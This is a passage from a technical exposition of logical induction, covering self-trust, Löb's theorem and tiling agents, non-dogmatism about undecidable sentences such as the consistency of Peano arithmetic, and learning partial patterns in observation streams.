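Suppose φₙ costs 20 cents today, and the market assigns a 10% chance to φₙ later costing more than 90 cents. Ignoring the error, the chance that this happens and φₙ is true must be at least 9%. Dividing by 10% gives a probability of at least 90% that φₙ is true, given that its price later exceeds 90 cents. This is consistent with a price of 20 cents today. If φₙ would cost about 90 cents in that case, its expected price in the other cases is about 12 cents, so the overall average is still 20.

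The error matters more when the later belief is unlikely. If εₙ is one percentage point, the 9% becomes 8%, and the conditional probability is at least 80%. If the chance of the later belief is only 1%, the same error leaves no guarantee. The theorem therefore gives an agent little assurance about conclusions it thinks it is very unlikely to reach.

Cₙ has to rise gradually because of paradoxical sentences. Let φₙ be "φₙ will cost less than 50 cents on day f(n)". If φₙ costs 50 cents or more that day, it is false, so a reasoner should give it a probability of almost zero conditional on that price, and a logical inductor does. A version of the theorem with a sharp cutoff would wrongly require at least 50%. The later price is so close to 50 cents that a gradually rising Cₙ is almost certainly near zero, and so both sides of the inequality are too. The inductor can therefore generally defer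 to its later self while recognising the cases in which its later self must be wrong.

### Why a theory cannot endorse its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove the corresponding statement about its own proofs, "if PA proves φ, then φ is true", only when it already proves φ, which makes the statement useless. This limit applies even though formal proof seems to deserve more trust than a market price. Martin Löb proved the result, *Löb's theorem*, in 1955, and it also holds for every stronger theory whose axioms a program can list.

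The proof uses a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if PA proves L, then φ". Assume that PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA proves "if PA proves L, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
2. PA can verify any particular proof in PA, so it also proves "PA proves L". Combining the two, PA proves φ, and by the assumption φ is true.
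3. PA can carry out the first two steps itself. It therefore proves "if PA proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
4. Since PA does prove L, it proves φ by the first two steps.

If φ is "1+1=3", the theorem implies that a consistent PA cannot even prove "if PA proves 1+1=3, then 1+1=3".

This is a serious obstacle for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. Suppose the agent considers building a successor that uses the same axioms and takes an action only after proving it safe. To approve this design in general, the agent must prove that any action the successor proves safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it can prove safe itself. It could instead give the successor a weaker theory, whose proofs its own theory can endorse. But the successor would have the same problem, so each generation would need a weaker theory than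 the last. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, introduced agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents and named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

The same trick does not work on a logical inductor. Let Mₙ be the sentence "if Mₙ costs more than 90 cents on day n, then 1+1=3". Since 1+1=3 is false, Mₙ is true exactly when it costs 90 cents or less on day n. By the same reasoning as for paradox resistance, its price approaches 90 cents, while the price of 1+1=3 stays near zero. Löb's argument relies on PA being able to prove that it has proved L. The corresponding step for a market would require exact knowledge of its own price, but introspection has a margin of error around the 90-cent threshold. The fixed date does less to block the argument, because a version of Löb's theorem also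 holds for programs that search only for proofs up to a given length.

### A probability that can describe itself

Three years before logical induction, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used a similar margin to avoid a related result by Alfred Tarski. Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive consistent theory cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then state the liar sentence. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, adds a symbol P for probability to the language and asks for coherent probabilities that satisfy a reflection principle:

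if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b.

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky explained how the reflection principle handles paradoxes. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 30%". The probability of G is exactly 30%. The principle makes the reasoner certain that this probability lies within any fixed range around 30%, however narrow, such as 29.99% to 30.01%, but not that it is exactly 30%. The reasoner gives a 30% chance that the probability is very slightly below 30%, and a 70% chance that it is not. Christiano said in the discussion that he was happy to accept this limitation, since he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when he writes code.

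The 2013 result assigns these probabilities once, with no daily revision. They are coherent, so the reasoner is logically omniscient. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as the market algorithm does, but it shows only that suitable probabilities exist, not how to compute them. Logical induction gives up the exact principle so that a program can compute its prices. On any particular day, its beliefs about its own prices may be badly wrong, and the margin disappears only in the limit.

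The earlier approach also has trouble endorsing itself. The forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves that coherent probabilities obeying the reflection principle must give probability zero to the claim that they are coherent and that the principle holds for every sentence. A reasoner with such probabilities is therefore certain that it is incoherent or disobeys the principle, even though neither is true. The post came out of an attempt to build a system that would give its own reflection principle positive probability and then strengthen itself by repeatedly conditioning on it. The proof rules this out but leaves room for weaker principles.

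Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* drops the requirement that every sentence have one definite probability. For some self-referential sentences, her theory gives only a range, which may be as wide as 0 to 1. She also argues for using a truth predicate to state principles about introspection. A range avoids the need for an exact value such as 50%, but an agent that has to compare expected payoffs still needs a way to turn the range into a decision.

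### Relying on a successor

If an agent could predict every decision of a more capable successor, it would not need the successor's abilities, so it has to trust the successor for more general reasons. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines its title term as reasoning about a mind, especially one similar to one's own, without being able to predict its exact outputs. In its example, people who could not predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue could still conclude, from how it searched through possible games, that it was trying to win. MIRI's *New report* (2015), on a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, says this matters for AI because a system that can improve itself needs to reason reliably about its future versions.

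Self-trust is a partial solution. A logical inductor can rely on next year's price without computing it now. But the theorem concerns the same market, which keeps everything it has learned. The standard philosophical objection to a general rule of deferring to one's future beliefs is that someone who expects to be drunk at midnight, and confident of driving home safely, should not adopt that confidence in the afternoon. A successor that discards information causes the same problem. The proof also requires that traders can see the market's prices, so it does not automatically extend to a successor that runs a different market. And an agent that trusts its successor's beliefs still has to establish that the successor will act well on them.

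Research on *tiling* addresses this last problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. One agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify the other when given the chance. Demski's project description, *Seeking collaborators*, identifies self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

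### Attempts at a tiling theorem

An early forum result on logical inductors concerns an agent that chooses between two actions each day by comparing their expected utilities. The agent eventually sees no advantage in handing its decisions to another fast program for any fixed number of days. The main assumption is that "whatever I do today" has nearly the same expected utility as the specific action the agent then takes, even if the other program made the last few choices.

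The proof extends trust one day at a time, and each day adds a small error. If each day's error could be as much as a thousandth of the largest possible utility, the total error is at most 1% over ten days but could be as large as that utility over a thousand. The errors shrink as the inductor learns, but if the number of days also grows, they may not shrink fast enough to keep the total small. The result also covers only rival programs whose choices a quick program can work out in advance. This excludes programs that decide by a long calculation or by consulting the inductor's prices, and a useful successor would probably do one or the other.

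*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tried to avoid the accumulating errors by looking only one step ahead. It concludes that an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors that do the same, under four assumptions:

- The expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the action the agent actually takes.
- The environment responds to what the agent does, regardless of how the agent chose it.
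- The agent can compute what a rival program would do, and copy it.
- The agent's expectation given some fact equals what it now expects its later self to estimate, given the same fact.

The ability to copy matters because an agent might otherwise have to become the rival program to get its results. In the post's example, an environment rewards a dance whose steps the agent can't quite remember, but another program knows them. The agent has a reason to turn itself into that program unless it can compute the steps itself, in which case it can perform the dance and keep its own way of choosing.

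The argument does not work for logical inductors because it needs exact equalities, which their prices only approach. The proof also requires an agent that always maximises expected utility. This conflicts with exploration, in which an agent occasionally tries an action it does not think best. An agent needs exploration to form reliable expectations about actions it would otherwise never take. In the comments, a reader objected to the assumption about later estimates because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its theory cannot decide. The post's author replied that the assumption was meant only for facts that the later self would already have settled, but became less confident that it held for every such condition.

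Demski and colleagues turned to *updateless* agents, which respond to each observation with the action that is best according to their original probabilities. If such an agent chooses its whole plan at once, and utility depends only on outward behaviour, tiling is easy to prove. For every plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent has no reason to prefer the first. But this agent makes every decision in one huge calculation and never has to trust a later choice. They also proved that an agent that makes each choice separately, knowing only the rule by which it will make later ones, sees no strict advantage in a self-modification that changes its response to one observation.

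That theorem assumes that the agent knows how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. The assumption is close to what Vingean reflection was meant to avoid. They propose to replace it with a theory of reasoners with limited computing power, and take logical induction as their starting point, but find two main gaps:

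- An updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.
- The agent needs to plan for every state of belief it might reach. On any given day, a market prices finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all those prices is much longer than any sentence in the list. The market therefore has no price for the claim that it will be in a particular state of belief.

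Sam Eisenstat's unpublished *Bayesian Logical Induction* fills the second gap by adding rules for sentences too long for the market to price, so that the market's daily changes become Bayesian updates. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few further conditions would be enough for a more realistic tiling theorem, but they do not prove one. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced an updateless agent based on logical induction, but no tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues describe that agent as not very good.

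*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to supply the missing theorem. It replaces perfect knowledge of a later choice's value with an estimate that may be wrong by up to ε, and shows that the agent then values self-modification at most ε more than staying unchanged. It also argues that the average of these errors over time falls to zero under further conditions. These include a strong form of independence between the agent's choices, although an agent that explores does not need it.

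Even if the argument is correct, a guarantee about average error is weak protection for an agent that can modify itself. The average can approach zero even if the error is large on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. On any of those days, the agent might wrongly conclude that it would benefit from rewriting itself. If it does so, it may never reach the later days on which it would have judged correctly.

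## A sentence that no proof will settle

A long enough calculation would settle every paradoxical sentence about a market's prices, but no calculation can settle an *independent sentence*, which is one that a theory can neither prove nor refute. For Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard example is "PA is consistent", which means that no proof from PA's axioms ends in a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that PA cannot prove this. PA cannot refute it either, because PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers and a refutation would prove something false about them. A logical inductor over PA still has to price the sentence every day, although the deductive process will never list it or its negation.

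### Trust in every finite stretch

Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let γₙ be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) symbols or fewer". Each γₙ is a theorem of PA, because PA can check every text up to that length. It is also quick to write, because it contains the definition of f and not the value of f(n). Provability induction therefore applies, so the price of γₙ on day n approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a program that searches for a contradiction in PA in a new way for each n. Eventually, the inductor expects by day n that the nth search will fail, even if that search would take longer than the age of the universe.

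The same result applies to theories stronger than PA, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, the price an inductor over PA gives to "ZFC has no contradiction within f(n) symbols" also approaches $1.

If a quick program can list a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches $1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then. A reasoner that presumed every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction would match the results above, but it would be wrong about each of these theories until its contradiction turned up.

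These results all concern searches of limited length. "PA is consistent" covers every length, and its price does not approach $1. Some truth assignments consistent with PA make "PA is inconsistent" true. They describe a number system containing a number that encodes a proof of a contradiction. That number is *non-standard*, meaning that nobody could reach it by counting up from zero. PA's axioms cannot exclude such numbers, and every γₙ is also true in these assignments, so the deductive process will never list anything that rules these assignments out.

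### A trader that never gets paid

P∞(φ) is the price that φ approaches in the long run. The *non-dogmatism* theorem states that P∞(φ) is below 1 unless the theory proves φ, and above 0 unless the theory refutes φ. The limiting probability that PA is consistent is therefore strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof uses a trader that starts with $1 and buys shares of φ as the price falls. It spends 50 cents when the price drops below 1/2, which buys at least one share, then 25 cents when it drops below 1/4, 12.5 cents below 1/8, and so on.

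| Price drops below | Cash spent | Total spent | Shares held, at least | Plausible value of shares, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents | 1 | $1 |
| 25 cents | 25 cents | 75 cents | 2 | $2 |
| 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents | 87.5 cents | 3 | $3 |
| 6.25 cents | 6.25 cents | 93.75 cents | 4 | $4 |

If the theory does not refute φ, some plausible truth assignment always makes φ true, and under that assignment each share is worth $1. If the price fell to zero, the trader would keep buying. Its plausible net worth would grow without limit, although it never spent more than $1 in total, so it would exploit the market. The price therefore cannot approach zero. A trader that buys "not φ" in the same way keeps the price of φ from approaching $1. (The trader phases in each purchase to keep its orders continuous.)

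This trader alone guarantees only a tiny minimum price. In the 2016 algorithm, trader number 10 in the list can gain at most $6,144 (3·2^11) if it never loses as much as $1. It could therefore make about 6,000 purchases before the algorithm had to stop the price from falling, and by then the price would have about 1,850 zeros after the decimal point.

### Simple sentences and endless lists of axioms

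Garrabrant and colleagues obtain a better bound from the complexity of the sentence. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. For some constant C > 0, which is the same for every sentence,

- P∞(φ) ≥ C·2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not refute φ;
- P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C·2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not prove φ.

The guaranteed minimum for a sentence that takes 100 bits to specify is 1,024 times the minimum for one that takes 110. "PA is consistent" is a fairly simple sentence, so its guaranteed minimum is relatively high. But the theorem doesn't specify the constant C, which depends on the inductor and the choice of computer, so the sentence's limiting probability could be 3% or 97%.

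Even if each sentence has a minimum probability above zero, a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC, can still have probability zero. Suppose that an inductor starts from pure logic, with a symbol for "is a member of" but no axioms about it. If it treated each axiom of ZFC as an independent coin toss, the first n axioms together would have probability 2^(−n), and the whole theory would have probability zero, even though each axiom had probability 1/2.

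*Uniform non-dogmatism* rules this out. If a program can list sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that are jointly consistent with the theory, then there is an ε > 0 such that P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n. Let φₙ be the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the limiting probability of φₙ never drops below ε, so all the axioms together have positive probability.

A reasoner can therefore adopt new axioms by conditioning on them. The price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at $1. The cap matters early on, when "φ and ψ" can cost more than ψ. If they cost 12 cents and 1 cent on day 17, the uncapped price is $12. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor over the original theory with ψ added. An inductor over PA can thus take on "PA is consistent" as an axiom and go on learning. It can also take on "PA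 is inconsistent", a false sentence that PA cannot refute. Both are possible only because the inductor has not become certain of either sentence.

### Certainty about a universal law

Many people would expect an endless run of successes to bring certainty. Gaifman's condition makes this expectation precise:

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

*Gaifman inductivity* is the corresponding condition for a learner that sees the instances one by one. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, defend the condition because it lets a reasoner confirm universal hypotheses. They also want a reasoner to give everything possible a nonzero probability, since no evidence can raise a Bayesian's probability from zero.

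These two aims conflict over the consistency of PA. Let ψ(x) be "no proof of a contradiction from PA has x symbols". PA proves every instance, so a coherent reasoner assigns probability 1 to each finite conjunction of instances. Under Gaifman's condition, "PA is consistent" must then have probability 1 and its negation probability 0, although the negation is consistent with PA. Hutter and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition and accept a weaker ban on zero probabilities.

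In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that coherent probabilities over PA that satisfy Gaifman's condition must give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The proof adds one quantifier at a time. PA can prove any true claim that some number passes a test a program can run. Gaifman's condition then fixes the probability of a "for every x" or "there is an x" sentence from its instances, however many quantifiers the sentence has. By Tarski's theorem, no program can therefore compute these probabilities or even approach them in the limit.

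Sawin and Demski's 2013 result rests on much weaker assumptions, requiring certainty only about the simplest universal laws, those whose instances a program can check one by one. According to MIRI's 2014 summary of their report, a computable reasoner that converges to certainty about every true law of this kind, and satisfies some plausible coherence conditions, will give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences one level more complex. These have the form "for every x there is a y such that…", where a program can check each pair of x and y. An example is "this program halts on every input", which means that for every input x there is a step y by which the program has stopped.

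A self-referential sentence shows how the clash arises. Suppose a program computes the reasoner's prices, and let D be the sentence "for every day x there is a later day y on which D costs less than 1 cent".

1. Suppose D is false. Then, from some day onwards, D always costs at least 1 cent. That is a true law that a program can check day by day, so the reasoner becomes certain of it. The law implies that D is false, so the price of D approaches zero. But the price never drops below 1 cent, which is a contradiction.
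2. So D is true, and its price keeps returning to less than 1 cent. If the price converges at all, its limit is at most 1 cent.

The same argument works for a thousandth of a cent. The result is perverse, because running the reasoner's program until the price is low enough confirms any instance of D. As a consequence of learning the simplest laws perfectly, the reasoner disbelieves a true law even after seeing arbitrarily many confirmed instances.

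Logical induction gives up Gaifman inductivity, which allows it to keep computable prices, coherence in the limit and non-dogmatism. The first step of the argument then fails, because the inductor need not become certain of the law about its later prices. Mercier and colleagues also show that giving up the condition has limited benefits. Some coherent probabilities over PA are then computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to them, but no coherent probabilities over PA are easier to compute than that. Mercier and colleagues think this makes them useless to finite beings, who can never tell how close the current guess is. This criticism applies to a logical inductor's final prices, but has less force against its daily prices, which are computable and covered by the results on timely learning.

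### What the price of an undecidable sentence means

If a sentence will eventually be proved or disproved, its price is a forecast of which will happen. "PA is consistent" will never be proved or disproved, so its price must mean something else.

If a share in a sentence paid $1 when the deductive process listed that sentence and nothing otherwise, prices would forecast provability, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out. Shares in "PA is consistent" and "PA is inconsistent" would both be worthless, although one of the sentences is true. The 2016 valuation avoids this by using plausible truth assignments. If the final price of "PA is consistent" is 70 cents, then 70% of the total weight is on truth assignments in which it is true.

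The price also has to fit the prices of related sentences. PA can prove that if ZFC is consistent, then so is PA. The final price of "ZFC is consistent" therefore cannot exceed that of "PA is consistent", even though neither share will ever pay out.

The 2016 algorithm also has one more practical reason to keep the price of "PA is consistent" above zero, which is that the sentence might be added as an axiom. On day n, the algorithm can't distinguish a process that will only ever list theorems of PA from one that will list "PA is consistent" tomorrow, so the limit on what any given trader can gain is the same for both. If the price fell too far, the trader that buys at 50 cents, 25 cents and so on would collect more shares than this limit allows, and each would be worth a dollar if the sentence appeared the next day.

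The final price depends partly on the order of the traders, and no theorem or observation will ever show that one order gave a better price than another. So 70 cents is not an estimate of how likely PA is to be free of contradictions that someone could write down.

### Settling the bet with a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want shares whose value depends on facts that someone can check. The simplest method, testing a sentence on the numbers up to t and letting t grow, can give the wrong answer. For example, "there is an x at least as large as every y" is false of the natural numbers, but it is true of the numbers up to t for every t, because x can be t itself.

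A Verifier, who holds the share, plays a game against a Falsifier. The game adapts an idea of the logician Jaakko Hintikka. If the sentence begins "there is an x", the Verifier picks a finite set of numbers and must defend the claim that one of them works. If it begins "for every x", the Falsifier picks the finite set and the Verifier must defend the claim for all of them. The players continue until no such phrases are left. A program then checks the remaining claim, and the winner gets $1.

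In this game, a Falsifier who doubts that PA is consistent must name particular proofs. A program checks them, finds no contradiction, and pays the Verifier. The Falsifier can't use non-standard numbers, since nobody can name one as a move. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a sentence constructively true if some program can play the Verifier and beat every program that plays the Falsifier. "PA is consistent" qualifies easily, because its Verifier never has to move. They state a theorem that the price of every constructively true sentence approaches $1 and that of every constructively false one approaches $0.

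That theorem is false for a market whose prices a program can compute, and D is a counterexample. If D is true, a program can win as Verifier by waiting for the Falsifier to name some days and then searching for a later day with a price below 1 cent. The theorem then implies that the price of D approaches $1, but the price keeps falling below 1 cent because D is true. If D is false, the Falsifier wins by naming a day after which the price never falls below 1 cent. The theorem then implies that the price approaches zero, but it stays at or above 1 cent after that day.

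The gap in the proof seems to be that the game has no deadline. Players may pass while they work out a move, so a Falsifier who is bound to lose can pass forever. Exploitation in this market counts only cash, so a trader who buys "PA is consistent" cheaply may wait forever to be paid, which is the problem the game was supposed to solve. Paying the holder $1 at once, and taking it back if anyone finds a contradiction, would fix this case. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe such a share for claims that evidence could refute but never finally confirm. But no payment rule can make computable prices converge to the truth for every sentence of D's form. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove a similar limit for sentences with four alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", and the argument from D shows that two layers are enough.

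They also object that the 2016 valuation takes a formal theory for granted. It values shares by what PA has not yet excluded, without explaining why anyone should believe PA. They want the explanation to be that traders who rely on PA make money. This is a good objection, and the game also better explains what "PA is consistent" is about, since it concerns proofs that someone could produce. The 2016 valuation has a sound existence proof and coherent final prices, but the price it gives this sentence is partly arbitrary. The arbitrariness should seldom matter to an agent that has to act, because any contradiction in PA that could affect the agent would have some finite length, and the inductor learns to price claims about contradictions of a given length correctly.

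## An environment of which only some parts can be predicted

An agent has to predict what it will observe as well as what follows from its axioms. Its environment usually contains a few regularities it can learn and much that it can't. A good method should learn the regularities however complicated the rest is. Bayesian reasoning can fail at this when the true environment is not among its hypotheses.

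### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only the hypotheses that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3. The reasoner starts by thinking them equally likely. Heads is twice as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. After h heads and t tails, the odds are 2^(h−t) to 1.

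For a fair coin, h − t is a random walk, and with probability 1 it eventually passes every bound in both directions. When heads lead by ten, the reasoner is 99.9% sure that the chance of heads is 2/3. When tails later lead by ten, it is just as sure that the chance is 1/3, and it keeps switching forever. Such near-certainty is typical. After 10,000 tosses, one side leads by about 80 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 10^24 to 1, and the reasoner has a 94% chance of being at least 99.6% sure of one of its two false hypotheses.

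The usual guarantee for Bayesian mixtures still holds, so the reasoner's total loss exceeds that of the better hypothesis by at most one bit. But in the long run the reasoner and both hypotheses each lose about 0.085 bits more per toss than someone who always says 1/2. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, part of Demski and Garrabrant's series on embedded agency, warns that without realizability a Bayesian may also be badly calibrated and may misjudge averages, hidden variables and causes. The reasoner is badly calibrated about the coin, since heads comes up only half the time when the reasoner gives it a probability near 2/3.

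Adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair would solve the problem, but a small agent can't always include the true hypothesis in its list. A market can correct the error without that hypothesis. Suppose the price of heads swings between about 33 and 67 cents in the same way. A trader with no hypothesis about the coin can sell a share at the high price and buy one at the low price, gaining about 17 cents a toss on average. With probability 1, its gains grow without bound while its losses stay bounded, so it exploits the market.

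### A stream in which every second bit is a copy

Suppose an agent observes a stream of bits in pairs. The first bit of each pair comes from a source too complex for the agent to predict, and the second bit copies the first, as in 00 11 11 00 11. Let φₙ be the sentence "the two bits of the nth pair are equal", and let p be its price just before the pair arrives. A trader buys 1 − p shares of φₙ. Each share turns out to be worth $1, so the trader gains (1 − p)² dollars on each pair.

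| Price of φₙ | Shares bought | Amount at risk | Gain when the pair arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 0.5 | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| 80 cents | 0.2 | 16 cents | 4 cents |
| 90 cents | 0.1 | 9 cents | 1 cent |
| 99 cents | 0.01 | 1 cent | 0.01 cents |

The trader never has more than 25 cents at risk, because each pair settles the trader's last purchase before the next one. If the price stayed at 80 cents, the trader would gain $4 every 100 pairs forever. In a market that no trader can exploit, the trader's total profit is finite, so the price of φₙ must approach $1. If this trader is number 10 in the 2016 algorithm's list, its profit is limited to $6,144, so the market can price φₙ at 50 cents at most 24,576 times after the trader joins.

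The first bits don't affect this argument, because the trader doesn't trade on them. A Bayesian hypothesis, however, must give a probability to every bit. Suppose that 10% of the first bits are ones, in an order too complex for any of a reasoner's hypotheses to predict. One hypothesis treats each first bit as a fair coin toss and each second bit as a copy of the first. The other treats all the bits as independent, each with a 10% chance of being a one. The first hypothesis has a log loss of one bit per pair. The second averages only 0.938 bits, even though it leaves out the copying, because it predicts the first bits much better. After 1,000 pairs, the odds favour the second hypothesis by about 2^62 to 1. A reasoner with only these two hypotheses would then see a one as the first bit of a pair and give the second bit a 10% chance of being a one.

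The trader is in effect a partial hypothesis. It bets only on the part of the stream it can predict, so errors about the rest can't count against it.

### Observations that no program can compute

The 2016 theorem assumes that a program can print everything the deductive process will ever list, which may not be true of a camera's recordings. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their assumptions exclude a list of random coin tosses. They add that one could build an inductor that receives a random bit each day, but they do not pursue the idea.

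The main result holds without the assumption. The algorithm sets each day's prices using only what the process has listed so far, so it can run while connected to a camera. The proof that no trader can exploit the prices relies on the traders' budgets and the cap on each day's gains, neither of which depends on where the list comes from. The proof therefore holds for any list that stays consistent, even if an adversary chooses each observation after seeing the prices. The only loss is that a program can no longer compute the prices without being given the observations.

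Many proofs of the theorems about what a market learns use traders that rerun the deductive process to find out which of their shares have paid out, but no trader can rerun a stream that no program can compute. The trader that bets on copied bits avoids this problem because the pairs arrive on a known schedule. In other cases, the designer can give the traders the past observations as input. There are still countably many possible trading programs, so the algorithm can combine them as before.

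### Conditioning on what the agent has seen

Instead of adding observations to the list of theorems, an agent can keep its original market and condition on them. Garrabrant and colleagues extend their result about conditioning on a single sentence to sequences. Let ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on be sentences that a quick program can write out and that are jointly consistent with the theory. The prices

Pₙ(φ given ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ)

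form a logical inductor over the theory with every ψ added.

This excludes the stream of copied bits, since no quick program can write out its complex half. The restriction is natural because a bet against the conditional prices amounts to a bet against the original prices of sentences that contain "ψ₁ and … and ψₙ", and a quick trader can place that bet only if it can write this conjunction. For a complex stream, it is safer to add the observations to the list.

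Another theorem covers streams of every kind, but it concerns the final prices. Add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, with no axioms about them, and read bₙ as "the nth bit is 1". For a finite string of bits σ, let P∞(σ) be the final price of the claim that the stream begins with σ, and let M be the universal semimeasure. There is a constant C > 0 such that

P∞(σ) > C·M(σ) for every σ.

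The final prices therefore lose at most log₂(1/C) bits more than Solomonoff's mixture on any stream. A market whose only input is mathematics ends up with probabilities as good as Solomonoff's for learning from observation, up to a constant.

The reverse is not true, since no positive constant C makes M(σ) at least C·P∞(σ) for every σ. Suppose the bits record which sentences of arithmetic are true. The final prices give positive probability to the set of consistent completions of Peano arithmetic. If M did the same, a program fed with coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing such a completion, which is impossible. For the same reason, conditioning M on the axioms of Peano arithmetic one by one does not work. As more axioms are added, the probability M gives to all of them together falls to zero, and the conditional probabilities may behave badly.

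An agent has only the current day's prices, never the final ones. A comparison with M is useful for the copied bits only if M learns to predict them. M's standard guarantee doesn't settle whether M does, because it compares M with predictors of the whole stream.

### Solomonoff's mixture and partial patterns

Hutter posed this question in 2004, and experts failed to answer it for six years. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) found that the answer depends on whether M is normalised, meaning that its probabilities for the next bit are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling they add up to less, because some programs stop printing. The normalised version learns to predict the copied bits, but the original can fail to.

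The positive result applies to every program f that reads any history of bits and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If f makes infinitely many predictions on the actual stream and all of them are correct, then the normalised probability of the bits that f predicts approaches 1, whatever the other bits are.

To prove this, Lattimore and colleagues considered the programs that print the true history and then a bit that contradicts f. They used f to detect the wrong bit, stopped each program there, and treated it as a program for a single finite string. The programs that print a given string and stop have much less total weight than those that print it and may continue, and the ratio of the first weight to the second falls to zero as the string grows. Flipping the string's last bit changes the first weight by at most a constant factor, so the wrong bit's share of the probability also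 falls to zero.

The negative result uses a stream built to run into programs that stop. An algorithm takes a number n and builds a string bit by bit while searching for programs. Whenever the programs found so far give one continuation a weight above 2^−n, it appends the opposite bit. Each step gives up at least 2^−n of weight, so the process must end. When it does, the two possible continuations have a total weight of at most 2·2^−n. But the string has a weight of at least about 1/n², since a program needs only the number n to produce it. For n = 20, ignoring constant factors, these figures are about 1/500,000 and 1/400, so nearly all the weight is on programs that print nothing more. Lattimore and colleagues chained such strings together and doubled every bit. On the resulting stream, M's probability for the copied bit keeps dropping a fixed distance below 1. The failure is limited, because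 this probability never falls below some positive level.

The 2011 proof depended on a result that its authors knew only from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public proof of that result. They proved in a different way that the normalised mixture learns the pattern, and also showed how fast. If eₙ is the probability that the mixture gives to the wrong value of the nth copied bit, the sum of eₙ² is always finite, though the sum of eₙ is infinite for some streams. The trader in the copied pairs leads to the same kind of bound on the squared errors, since its profit is their sum.

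The errors 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have this property. Their squares add up to about 0.64, while the errors themselves add up to infinity. The probability that every copied bit will be correct is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which is zero. A predictor with these errors becomes almost certain that the next bit will follow the pattern, yet remains certain that some later bit will break it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with someone who watches the sun rise each day and also receives a daily message from an unexplained black box. The person could come to expect that the sun will one day fail to rise, while remaining confident that it will rise tomorrow. Black boxes that have this effect are extremely rare. No program can generate their messages, and the messages have probability zero under every computable distribution.

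The bound on the squared errors grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound is possible. They did find a polynomial bound for classification, the application that motivated the 2011 paper. In classification, a learner sees an image, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label. The images may follow no simple distribution even if the rule for labelling them is simple. If a program of k bits computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the bound on the squared errors grows only slightly faster than k³.

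### Incomplete models

Copying is only one kind of partial pattern. Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* defines an *incomplete model* as a convex set of probability distributions over streams of observations. A convex set that contains two distributions also contains every mixture of them. Convexity is a reasonable requirement because someone who can't rule out either of two distributions can't rule out that a coin toss chose between them.

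The incomplete model for the copied bits contains every distribution under which the second bit of each pair is certain to match the first. Other models restrict the probability of an observation without fixing it. Suppose a sensor reports 0, 1 or 2, and 30% of the time it malfunctions and reports one of the three at random. Each report has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring. The model for this sensor contains every distribution that satisfies this condition.

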